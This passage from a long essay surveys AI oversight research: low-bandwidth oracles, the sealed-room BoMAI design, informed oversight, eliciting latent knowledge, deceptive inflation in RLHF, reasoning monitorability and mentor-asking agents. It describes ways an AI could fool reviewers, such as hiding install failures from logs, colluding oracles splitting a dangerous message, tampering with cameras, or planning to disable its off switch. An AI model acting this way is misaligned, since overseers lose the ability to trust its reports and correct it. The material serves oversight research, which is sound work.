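Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, leaves the oracle's motive to influence readers in place but removes its means of doing so. People compile a list of answers that they are confident cannot lead to an escape, and the oracle chooses one. People always read the answer, and the oracle receives its reward after they have seen the results.

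For example, investors could ask which of 101 companies' shares will do best over the next week. The oracle would get a reward of 1 if its choice came first, 0.9 if it came eleventh and 0 if it came last. The design also allows questions with no objective answer. To find out which research project deserves money, a foundation could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this judgement to be entirely subjective. That makes the design much more flexible but also gives the oracle a reason to choose the project most likely to impress the judges.

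Vetting the list does not prevent self-confirming predictions. Suppose share A would rise by 8% and share B by 5% without any prediction, and that naming a share adds two percentage points to its rise. If the oracle named B, B would rise by only 7%, so A would still be the right answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a question "top answer preserving", because people's knowledge of the answer does not change which answer is best. If naming a share added six points, B would rise by 11% and beat A. The oracle could then earn full marks by naming either share, and its choice would determine the winner. A reviewer who checked only the list would miss this problem, because the share names themselves are harmless.

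The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current answer, so that it has no incentive to spread a dangerous message over several answers. Using several oracles creates a similar risk. Suppose reviewers trust messages of up to 5 bits and want an answer from 1,024 possibilities. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but vetting the 32 possible messages from each oracle does not vet the 1,024 combinations, so the two could collude by each supplying half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this arrangement safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle.

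### A theorem about a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, a system whose design removes the motive to influence the outside world but still lets a person read and reward every answer. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward, so it gains nothing from what the operator does after leaving.

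This works only if BoMAI models its rewards correctly. If nobody has ever altered the computer's memory, BoMAI's past rewards might fit two explanations equally well. The reward could be the number the operator enters or the number stored in that memory. Under the second explanation, BoMAI might predict a higher reward from tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory.

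Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells receives a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, three extra cells make a model a thousand times less probable at the outset. The idea is that a model of the room alone should need less memory than one that also covers events outside it.

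They call a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. Their safety theorem is:

lim_{β→0} P(there is an episode i₀ after which BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1

In other words, a severe enough penalty on memory makes it as likely as desired that BoMAI eventually stops seeing any advantage in influencing the outside world. The theorem doesn't establish when this happens. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still offers only informal arguments about BoMAI's behaviour before then.

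The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers, which makes the algorithm impractical because it would have to simulate the whole world. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that the memory use of the better programs on a public leaderboard grew with the size of their environments. They present this only as a proof of concept, and it falls well short of testing the assumption. Finally, the proof assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

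Even if every assumption holds, BoMAI has a strong motive to influence one reader, the operator who gives the rewards. It gains from solutions that convince the operator, which need to be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise errors. Cohen and colleagues do not consider such deception dangerous, because people can discover a faulty solution, learn from it and return better prepared. They suggest having a team ask for the strongest argument against each new proposal. Their reasoning seems sound for a faulty proof but is less reassuring for a faulty bridge, which can collapse before anyone discovers the error, whether or not BoMAI had any interest in the outcome.

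### Whether manipulation needs a motive

If manipulation requires an intention to influence someone, an oracle without that intention cannot manipulate anyone. In *Manipulative Machines*, the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors argue that manipulation does not require intention. Their plain-language summary from Cardiff University, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, discusses whether algorithms such as Instagram's can manipulate people without intending to. One answer is that an influence counts as manipulation if it bypasses a person's rational decision-making.

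Pepp and her co-authors think the intention-free account is too broad as it stands. In their counterexample, another person gives a man called Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but they do not think the other person has manipulated him. They hope to revise the account so that it covers manipulative algorithms but not Daniel's case.

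A counterfactual oracle whose accurate forecast frightens a reader is somewhat like the person who affects Daniel. The case is less clear if developers compare several oracles and keep the one whose answers people act on most often. The developers would then be selecting the most persuasive oracle, even if none of the oracles had tried to persuade anyone. Reward schemes for individual answers would not prevent this, so developers would also have to avoid choosing between oracles by how people respond to them, as Bengio and colleagues require for their predictor.

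A reviewer can look for wording that influences the reader without giving a reason, such as false urgency or flattery, though she cannot see the intentions behind it. She can also ask the system to give the same answer as just a number.

### The reviewer's remaining work

With a counterfactual oracle, most of the review happens before anyone asks the question. The reviewer checks that the question is precise enough for the automated scorer and that, if the answer is erased, staff will carry out any test needed to score it. She also considers whether a true answer could do harm. An accurate list of the banks most likely to fail could start a run on them, even if the oracle had nothing to gain from one. Later, someone has to allow for how publishing a forecast could affect its accuracy. None of this requires the reviewer to be as capable as the oracle. If the design's assumptions fail, however,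 she again has to look for manipulation in the answers.

The reviewer of a low-bandwidth oracle can examine every permitted answer in advance. For each one, she should ask what would happen if people acted on it and it were the worst choice on the list, and whether announcing it could make it come true. She also needs to know what other oracles are answering at the same time. The operator in BoMAI's sealed room has the hardest job because he must judge whether a solution is correct, and the full gap between his abilities and the AI's affects that judgment.

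These designs help much less with questions the AI asks. A question such as "How many nurses work on the night shift?" is neither true nor false, so a counterfactual scorer cannot compare it with the outcome. A request for permission gets no reply if nobody reads it. A system that needs replies to do its work therefore cannot be rewarded only when people ignore its output, and once its rewards depend on replies, it has a reason to word its questions to get the replies it needs.

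## Models of what a reviewer must know

To judge a question from the system, a reviewer needs to know about the system and its environment as well as the question's wording. Suppose the file-keeping system asks again whether it may delete all logs older than ninety days. The reviewer needs to know what information the system has about the logs, what its training rewarded, and how it arrived at this request. The reviewer also needs to know which files the system can reach, whether the disk gauge it relies on is accurate, and what would happen if the answer were yes.

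If she knows about only one of these, she can make a bad mistake. She might establish that the system sincerely believes a backup holds copies of every log, and approve the request, when neither she nor the system knows that the backup has been failing for a month. Systems can be wrong about their surroundings, as some were about their test environments in 2026. She might instead check the backup and the disk herself, find everything in order, and approve the request without knowing that the system chose ninety days because its worst mistake is in a log from day ninety-one, and that it will ask to thin out the backups next week.

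The reviewer needs to know only the facts that would change her decision. Unfortunately, the system may be better than she is at identifying those facts.

### Informed oversight

The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this difficulty the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight* (2016), a wiki entry by jessicat, describes an overseer B who gives a reward B(y) for each output y that an agent A produces. The overseer wants the agent to do its best by some standard U(y), such as the real quality of the work, but the agent maximises B(y). This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict any error in it. If A can predict that B will overrate an output, it will produce that output.

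Christiano uses plagiarism as an example, as does Saunders in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. An agent has to write an original critical essay using a library, and the overseer has time to look at only a small fraction of the books. The agent knows which books it used. Even if the overseer is a much better critic than the agent, she may reward a copied essay because she never opened the book it came from.

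One might expect a sufficiently intelligent overseer to notice anyway, but jessicat gives examples in which extra intelligence does not help. Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in only part of its grid. The overseer wants to know whether the part fits some complete solution. She can solve the puzzle herself, but most of her solutions will not match the agent's numbers. (A computer could settle the matter at once for a newspaper Sudoku, so the example needs an enormous grid.)

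A cleaner example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The agent picks a string of digits beginning with 111, applies the function and hands in the result. The agent knows how the original begins because it chose the string, but an overseer who sees only the result can't tell whether it began with 111, even if she is more intelligent than the agent.

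An unsigned reply on Arbital's *Informed oversight* page points out that in both cases the agent could prove its claim by showing the full grid or the original string. It is easy to reward the agent for doing so. Cases are harder when the overseer wants something to be absent. jessicat imagines an overseer who wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages. Someone who knows the code can prove that a picture contains a message, but there is no short proof that it contains none.

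Most review of a confined AI resembles the cat pictures case. A reviewer can show that a question is unsafe by decoding one message, but no document the system attaches could show that a question is safe. The Arbital reply concludes that the overseer needs a way to obtain the arguments against an output. Debate and critique, which use other systems to look for faults, are attempts to provide one.

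### Penalties scaled to the chance of detection

Saunders proposes to make up for rare detection with heavy punishment. He takes the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must become more severe as it becomes less certain.

Suppose an undetected violation earns the agent 1, doing nothing earns it 0, and the overseer detects 1% of violations. With a penalty of P for detected violations, a violation earns 0.99 − 0.01P on average, which is worse than doing nothing only if P exceeds 99. If the overseer detects a share p of violations, the penalty must exceed (1 − p)/p to make a violation worse than doing nothing.

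To deter plagiarism, the overseer would compare the essay with books drawn at random. If the agent copied one book and she reads 100 from a library of a million, she will draw the copied book for one essay in 10,000, so the penalty has to exceed 9,999. If she can notice the copying only with two particular books side by side, she will draw both for about one essay in 100 million, and the penalty has to be about 100 million.

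In theory, any chance above zero of catching a violation is enough, but the overseer has to know that the chance is above zero. This requires a set of possible clues that is certain to include one for every kind of violation. A library provides such a set for plagiarism, but it is hard to say what the set would be for a question that manipulates its reader. The agent must also understand the scheme. Saunders assumes it does, but an agent that learned only by trial and error would copy about 10,000 essays, on average, before receiving its first penalty.

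Large penalties also make false alarms a serious problem. Suppose the penalty is still 99 and an honest essay earns 0.5. If the overseer wrongly accuses 1 honest essay in 1,000, honesty still earns about 0.4 on average. If she wrongly accuses 1 in 100, it earns about −0.5, and copying, which earns 0, becomes the better choice. The scheme therefore requires a false alarm rate well below the share of violations that the overseer detects. Saunders touches on this problem when he considers using every possible short text as a clue, since some of those texts might convince an overseer that all safe actions are forbidden.

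He spends more time on agents that are unsure whether they are breaking a rule. An agent that has not read the whole library may be unsure whether its essay happens to resemble some book. An essay on Shakespeare could resemble dozens of books, while one on an obscure blog post could resemble hardly any, so the agent will choose the blog post even if the overseer would much rather read about Shakespeare. Worse, a fixed penalty rewards the agent for making any violation hard to find. If two essays are equally likely to break the rule, the agent will prefer the one whose violation would be visible only with two books side by side.

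Saunders proposes setting a larger penalty for a violation the less likely the overseer was to detect it. The agent then gains nothing by making violations obscure, and its incentives depend only on how likely it is to commit one. He admits that nobody would know the detection probabilities exactly. Underestimating them to be safe would still deter known violations, because the penalties would be larger than necessary, but it would remove only some of the agent's excessive caution.

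He also suggests using the method to keep an AI in its box. The operators would shut the system down at a random moment, examine its memory, and penalise it if it was planning to disconnect its off switch or trying to hide information. This would require the system to be safe and transparent at the start, and the operators to be able to detect any departure from that state. A penalty is also a weak deterrent for a system that expects to be out of reach before anyone can impose one.

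An overseer could instead reward the agent for explaining what she has missed. Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding an agent for its action plus how informative its explanation is. But a good explanation of a bad action lowers the reward for the action, so the agent will either keep quiet or choose actions that are easy to explain. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposes that the overseer rate the action before she reads the explanation and reward only explanations that are new to her.

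An agent that has found a way to disguise plagiarism would then do best to use it once and explain it, collecting both rewards. The overseer would recognise the trick from then on, so it would earn nothing more. This resembles the rewards software companies pay people for reporting security flaws. Saunders warns that an agent may learn to use a trick some time before it learns to explain it, and that explanations help only if the overseer can apply them to similar cases. A more basic difficulty with permissions is that the overseer learns from the first use of each trick, which is too late if that use deletes the only copy of the logs.

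### Eliciting latent knowledge

Asking the system directly would be simpler, if its answers were honest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this possibility in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A part of the AI called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera would show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them.

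Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. In one plan, the diamond stays on its pedestal. In another, someone takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The two videos look the same, so people will approve either plan.

The owners could install more cameras and point some of them at one another, or send someone in to look. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough AI might find plans that fool them all. In the worst case, the AI would incapacitate the visitor and write the visitor's report itself.

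The predictor, however, must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. This knowledge is latent, meaning it is inside the system but not visible in the video. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple break-ins where they are sure of the answer, and hope it keeps answering honestly when the plans become too complicated for them to follow.

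It might, but training could equally produce a reporter that works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both kinds give the same answers about every break-in that people understand. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and then the reporter that imitates people's judgement answers that the diamond is safe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. An honest weather reporter can be wrong about whether it was sunny yesterday. With enough capability and information, however, a system's honest answers are also correct, so a developer might reward correct answers and hope that this produces honesty.

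Their example of how this fails is a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct. Suppose an engineer correctly labels 1,000 pieces of code for its training. A system that reports whether the code works will match all 1,000 labels, and so will a system that predicts what she would say. The two differ only on code with a fault too subtle for her to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method uses only the system's behaviour and doesn't favour any one of the systems that do equally well, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer. This holds even if she makes no mistakes during training, as long as she would make some elsewhere.

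Mistakes during training make matters worse. Suppose she mislabels 30 of the 1,000 pieces, always for the same reason, so that a system could learn the pattern. The honest system now scores 970, and the one that predicts her labels scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system capable enough to maximise its score will then be dishonest. Labels with such mistakes give the system that predicts her a higher score than the honest one, whereas labels that are correct but cover only easy cases just fail to rule it out.

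The impossibility theorem shows only that honesty is not guaranteed. Real training methods favour some systems over others that score equally well, and Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that the most natural way to answer questions would be to translate the predictor's own understanding. Nobody yet knows how often training would favour the honest system. Christiano and colleagues hoped in 2021 for significant progress within a year. The 2026 paper offers no solution, and it avoids a further problem by assuming that the system's concepts match ours.

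More testing would not settle the matter either if it covered only cases people can judge. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict a system's behaviour in new situations from its past behaviour alone, assuming that an internal model of the world guides the system.

Friedl and colleagues also distinguish between facts hidden from a reviewer because she lacks the data and facts hidden because she lacks the skill to interpret it. Astronomers had inferred that Neptune existed but could not see it until September 1846, when a telescope solved the problem. Someone supervising a drone may receive every laser measurement the drone does and still be unable to tell from the raw numbers what is in front of it, so more data would not help her.

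### Reviewers who see part of the record

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what a system learns when its reviewers see only part of what it did. This is the Neptune kind of problem, known as partial observability. They study it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare two attempts at a task and choose the better one. A program infers from many such choices how much people value each outcome, and the system learns to produce outcomes that score highly.

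In their model, an attempt is a sequence of states s with a true value G(s). The reviewer sees only an observation o, such as a log file. She has a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and values the observation at the average of G over that belief:

V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

The reviewer prefers observation o to another observation o′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))), where a larger β means she picks the better-looking one more reliably. Ordinary training ignores the difference between what she saw and what happened, so the system learns to maximise how good its work looks on average (J_obs in Lang and colleagues' notation), when the developers wanted it to maximise how good the work is on average (J).

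Their main example is a system that installs software. It has already installed a driver and can now stop, try to install a larger package, or try to install it with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log. Stopping is worth 1, a successful installation 11, a failure that appears in the log −4, and a hidden failure −5. If only the driver appears in the log, the reviewer cannot tell whether the system stopped or hid a failure. Her suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure.

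The table gives the true and apparent averages in two cases that Lang and colleagues simulated. In the easy case, the installation succeeds half the time and her suspicion is 50%. In the hard case, it succeeds one time in ten and her suspicion is 90%.

| | Easy: true | Easy: apparent | Hard: true | Hard: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
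| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the easy case, the system ought to install the package and log any errors, but hiding them looks better to the reviewer. When a hidden installation fails, she values the log at −2 (halfway between 1 and −5), although the true value is −5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system raises its apparent score by making reviewers overestimate its work more than they would under the best policy.

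In the hard case the system ought to stop, but the suspicious reviewer would take the short log as a sign that it had hidden a failure. So the system attempts an installation that will probably fail, so that the reviewer can at least see from the log that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, in which the system does worse work in order to make the reviewer underestimate that work less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

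They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and training leads to a policy that looks best but is not truly best, that policy must show at least one of these two failures relative to any truly best policy that does not look best. The theorem holds even if the system does not want to deceive anyone.

Greater suspicion prevents the deception in the easy case but causes the wasted effort in the hard one, so it is not a general remedy. With these values, the system no longer benefits from hiding errors in the easy case once her suspicion exceeds five sixths. Lang and colleagues calculated this kind of threshold in advance, and their simulated system changed its behaviour exactly where they predicted.

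Accurate knowledge of the system would help. If the reviewer in the easy case knew that it always tried the installation and hid the errors, she would recognise every short log as a failure and value the policy correctly at 3. Lang and colleagues show that a reviewer who knows the system's exact policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly gives the right feedback on average, whatever she can observe. They consider the assumption of such a reviewer unrealistic. The policy also changes throughout training, so she would have to keep relearning it.

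*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses the same model and defines a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J, its apparent average minus its true average. In the easy case, the error is 1.5 for hiding errors and −3 for stopping. A reviewer can tolerate an error that is the same for every policy, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. Errors that differ between policies, as these do, are harmful because they can change the ranking.

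### Correcting for what the reviewer believes

If developers cannot show the reviewer more, they can try to correct for what she did not see. They could infer her values from her choices if they knew what she believes on seeing each log.

Lang and colleagues derive the condition under which this succeeds. Let B be the matrix of her beliefs and Γ the matrix that adds up the values of individual states to give the value of a whole attempt. Her choices determine the value of every attempt, up to a constant that makes no difference, exactly when

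ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

This means that any change to the values of states that alters the value of some attempt must also alter her feedback. Otherwise, even unlimited feedback leaves the values ambiguous.

The software example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off, so her choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If she thinks the cases are equally likely, her choices fit a value of 11 for both, but they also fit 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off. A system that adopted the second pair of values would switch error messages off to earn a bonus that nobody intended.

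Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated reviewers in four cases where ordinary training had led to a wrong policy. The correction found the best policy in three of them. Ambiguity explains the one failure, and they attribute one of the successes to luck because their theory predicts ambiguity there too. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small errors in the developers' model of the reviewer's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Where ambiguity remains, the correction can do worse than ordinary training.

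Developers probably could not write down what a person believes about every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace whole histories with a short list of features that the person cares about. They recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and reviewers who thought it had grasped the ball rated it highly. Developers who knew of the mistake could correctly treat the rating as praise for grasping the ball rather than for hovering in front of it.

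Their model also covers reviewers who see everything but do not understand it, like the drone's supervisor. In one example, a person rates blocks of code by four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Only one block contains a security flaw, and she does not notice it. Her ratings therefore contain no information about how much she dislikes security flaws, and a program that learns from her ratings might conclude that she likes such flaws.

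The remedy is to show her another block with a flaw she does notice. Suppose she gives valid code 5 points and deducts 10 for a flaw. She rates the block with the unnoticed flaw at 5 and an otherwise identical block with an obvious flaw at −5. The program can calculate the 10-point deduction from the difference and correct her first rating from 5 to −5, even though she never found the flaw in that block.

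In general, the correction works if the features she perceives in the examples can be combined to describe every outcome the system could produce. Lang and Forré call a model of her beliefs complete when it meets this condition. Completeness is quite a strong demand. To correct the rating, someone must know that the block contains a flaw and that she missed it. It is not obvious who would know this about code written by a system more capable than its developers.

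Lang and Forré partly relax the demand that developers know the reviewer's exact features. A richer set is enough if the reviewer's features can be calculated from it. They suggest taking this set from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already include most concepts that people use. They call the proposal preliminary and hope that others will test it.

Even a successful correction changes only what the system learns from the reviewer's ratings, because she has already approved the flawed code. This may be acceptable for a system in training. But when a confined AI asks permission to delete files, her decision is the safeguard, and a later correction does not restore the deleted files.

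### Written reasoning and internal representations

Review would be much easier if the reviewer could see how the system arrived at its output. jessicat considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes, which would reveal all the information the agent used, but objects that the overseer would have to understand something about the agent's mental architecture.

This objection is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because a reviewer can read the reasoning as ordinary text. If the file-keeping system wrote that it wanted to remove the record of its own mistake, she could refuse without any theory of neural networks. Lang and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2024 report that its o1 model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. A reviewer could hardly tell from the answers alone that the model did so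 knowingly.

However, written reasoning is still an output, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. It is most informative while nobody rewards the system for how that reasoning reads. Once reviewers reward reasoning that looks good, the reasoning becomes part of the observation in Lang and colleagues' model, and the system has the same incentive to tidy it up as to tidy up a log.

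In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was less monitorable. When reasoning is less monitorable, finding nothing wrong in it is weaker evidence that the motive is innocent. Suppose that 1 question in 100 has a bad motive, and that reading the reasoning exposes 80% of bad motives and never raises a false alarm. A question whose reasoning looks innocent then has about a 0.2% chance of having a bad motive. If reading exposes only 40%, the chance triples to about 0.6%, even though the reviewer has read just as carefully and still seen nothing wrong.

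A reviewer can also examine a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. These contain whatever the network is using to produce its answer. One approach is to train a probe, a small program that estimates from the activations whether the network represents a statement as true. Friedl and colleagues cite several methods for predicting a language model's beliefs, including *Activation oracles* (2025), which trains language models to explain activations. They caution that AI systems may not have beliefs that anyone can interpret.

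Looking inside a system has a clear advantage over asking it questions, because two systems that behave identically may differ internally. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues applies to training methods that depend only on behaviour. But people normally train a probe on statements whose truth they know, which brings back the problem of the vault. A network might represent both "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "a person would think the diamond is on the pedestal". These are both true or both false in every example that people can label, so the probe could learn either. If a language model explains the activations in words, its explanation is another AI output that somebody has to judge.

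Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, translates activations into a longer list of features that people can often recognise. Lang and Forré's proposal for modelling reviewers relies on the hope that these features capture the concepts people use. When the system asks for permission, a reviewer might check for a feature such as "concealing an error". Finding it would be a good reason to refuse, or at least to investigate, but its absence would be less informative because the list may not include the system's actual motive.

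Even a perfect probe would reveal only what the system believes. In the case of the failing backup, it would show that the system believes copies of the logs exist, but somebody would still have to check the backup.

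## Systems that ask people before they act

If the file-keeping system had recognised that it had little information about the backup, it could have asked someone to check before it deleted anything. Several researchers have built safety arguments on this idea. The system estimates whether its situation is unfamiliar or a mistake would be irreversible. If either is true, it asks a mentor and learns from the reply so that it needs to ask less often. The mentor is usually a person but could be a program that people already trust.

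Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of how trying actions can cause permanent loss. In one world, action a earns 1 point every time, and action b leads to a trap where the agent earns nothing forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by risking the trap.

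Standard guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that no mistake is permanent, or that someone returns the agent to the start after each attempt. Algorithms that rely on these resets tend to explore at random, and Kosoy points out that they eventually enter every trap they encounter. If a mentor who knows which action is safe could advise the agent, it would not have to experiment.

### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

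*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models a system that faces a new situation at each of T steps. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The system's chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps is the product of the probabilities for the actions it takes, and its regret is a mentor's chance minus its own.

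The goal is for total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, and for the share of steps on which the system asks to approach zero as well. Many learning guarantees make only the average regret per step small. That is not enough here because small risks add up over many steps, as they do over Turchin's ticks.

The first result is that, without further assumptions, any system whose rate of asking falls to zero will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in some environments, even though its mentor never would. The proof divides the situations the system could face into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the system identify the safe action in the next.

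Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the system asks 1,000 questions. Those questions cover at most a tenth of the sections, so the system must guess on about 900,000 steps and will get about 450,000 of them wrong. If a wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result needs two more assumptions. The mentor's policy (the rule that determines her action in each situation) must belong to a class that the system knows in advance and that is simple enough to learn. The policy must also satisfy a condition that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation:

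|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ is the chance that an action avoids catastrophe, and L is a constant. If x′ is very similar to x, doing in x what the mentor did in x′ can be only slightly more dangerous than doing what she would do in x.

The algorithm gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following and uses the weights to choose an action. It then looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that same action. If it finds none, it asks her. It also asks at random times, and reduces the weights of policies that predicted the wrong reply. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the search for a similar situation limits the damage from each mistake.

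Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to worlds where actions have lasting effects and the system must also earn rewards. They compare the system's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start. If the mentor goes to "Heaven" and the system goes to "Hell", the system's regret is close to the maximum. Some earlier definitions would count that system as a success, because nobody could do better once in Hell.

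They prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in this one. The guarantee covers every way of assigning risks that fits the assumptions, including ways that treat missing out on particular states as the harm. An algorithm therefore cannot meet it by doing nothing, which is often safe but rarely earns much. To do nearly as well as the mentor under all of these assignments, it has to reach much the same states, where it collects about the same rewards.

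The number of questions is a serious practical problem. It grows roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, this allows for questions on about 3% of a million steps if n = 1, 53% if n = 10 and 93% if n = 100. If n = 10, the share falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the system some data at the start could reduce the number of questions considerably.

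The system must also measure similarity perfectly. Their example is a pair of X-rays showing spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which usually mean about the same risk of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two X-rays as very different. Text has many such cases. "Delete all logs older than ninety days" and "Delete all logs newer than ninety days" differ by one word, and a system that treated them as similar would not ask about the second if it had already asked about the first.

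### Assuming the worst

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) does not use a measure of similarity. It assigns probabilities to many models of how the world might work. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across them. If every plan's worst-case reward is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor, with some randomness, when it estimates that the mentor would get much more reward.

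In the long run, this agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero. It also probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Suppose nobody has ever wiped a backup. One of the agent's models matches the real world until someone wipes a backup, after which every reward is zero forever. The agent has no evidence against it, because the model has matched the real world so far. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps considering this model, so the worst case for wiping a backup is always zero reward.

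The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability it initially gave the twin. If w is one in a million, the designers need β = 0.99999999 to be 99% sure. They can make w larger by letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while at the start.

This result is appealing because the designers don't have to list or define the disasters they fear. It applies to any event that a program could recognise within the computing limits of the agent's models. The agent also avoids unprecedented events that would have been welcome, unless the mentor causes them first. The protection depends on what the mentor has already done. Once the mentor has wiped one obsolete backup, wiping a backup is no longer unprecedented, though wiping the last one still is.

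The agent, as Cohen and Hutter define it, could run only with a very simple set of models. They hope workable approximations would keep some of its caution. Their performance results apply only in the limit, so it is unclear from those results how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor or how many questions it asks along the way.

### An adviser who never enters a trap

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action, letting an adviser act in its place. The adviser has to be "sane", meaning she never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with probability greater than some small ε.

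The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. A sane adviser never enters a trap, so anything she might do is safe. If even one hypothesis rules the action out, the agent delegates to the adviser. It drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, so it can gradually do more by itself.

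A sane adviser can be bad at the task. If an agent has to choose among 100 harmless slot machines, an adviser who picks one at random is sane for any ε below 1/100. The agent can still end up close to the best possible result, because it uses the adviser only to find out what is safe.

The number of delegations grows slowly, with the fourth root of the planning horizon. Ignoring other factors, an agent that plans over a trillion steps would delegate about 1,000 times and lose about 0.1% of the best possible reward. But the bounds for any single hypothesis also grow with N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. Even 100 hypotheses, which is very few for anything resembling the real world, would multiply both figures by 1,000, and the bound would then allow the agent to lose all of the reward.

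The table compares the four results.

| | What the mentor must be like | What the proof promises | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Follows a fixed policy from a known class | Nearly as safe as the mentor | Perfect measure of similarity |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Follows a fixed policy from a known class | Nearly as much reward as the mentor, even if errors are permanent | Perfect measure of similarity |
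| Cohen and Hutter | Follows one of the policies that the agent considers possible | Eventually at least as much reward as the mentor, and probably no unprecedented event caused by the agent | Far too much computation |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | Close to the best possible reward | Finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions |

A guarantee that an AI system will do nearly as well as its mentor is worth little if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid uses where no such mentor exists.

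### What is lost when the system words its own questions

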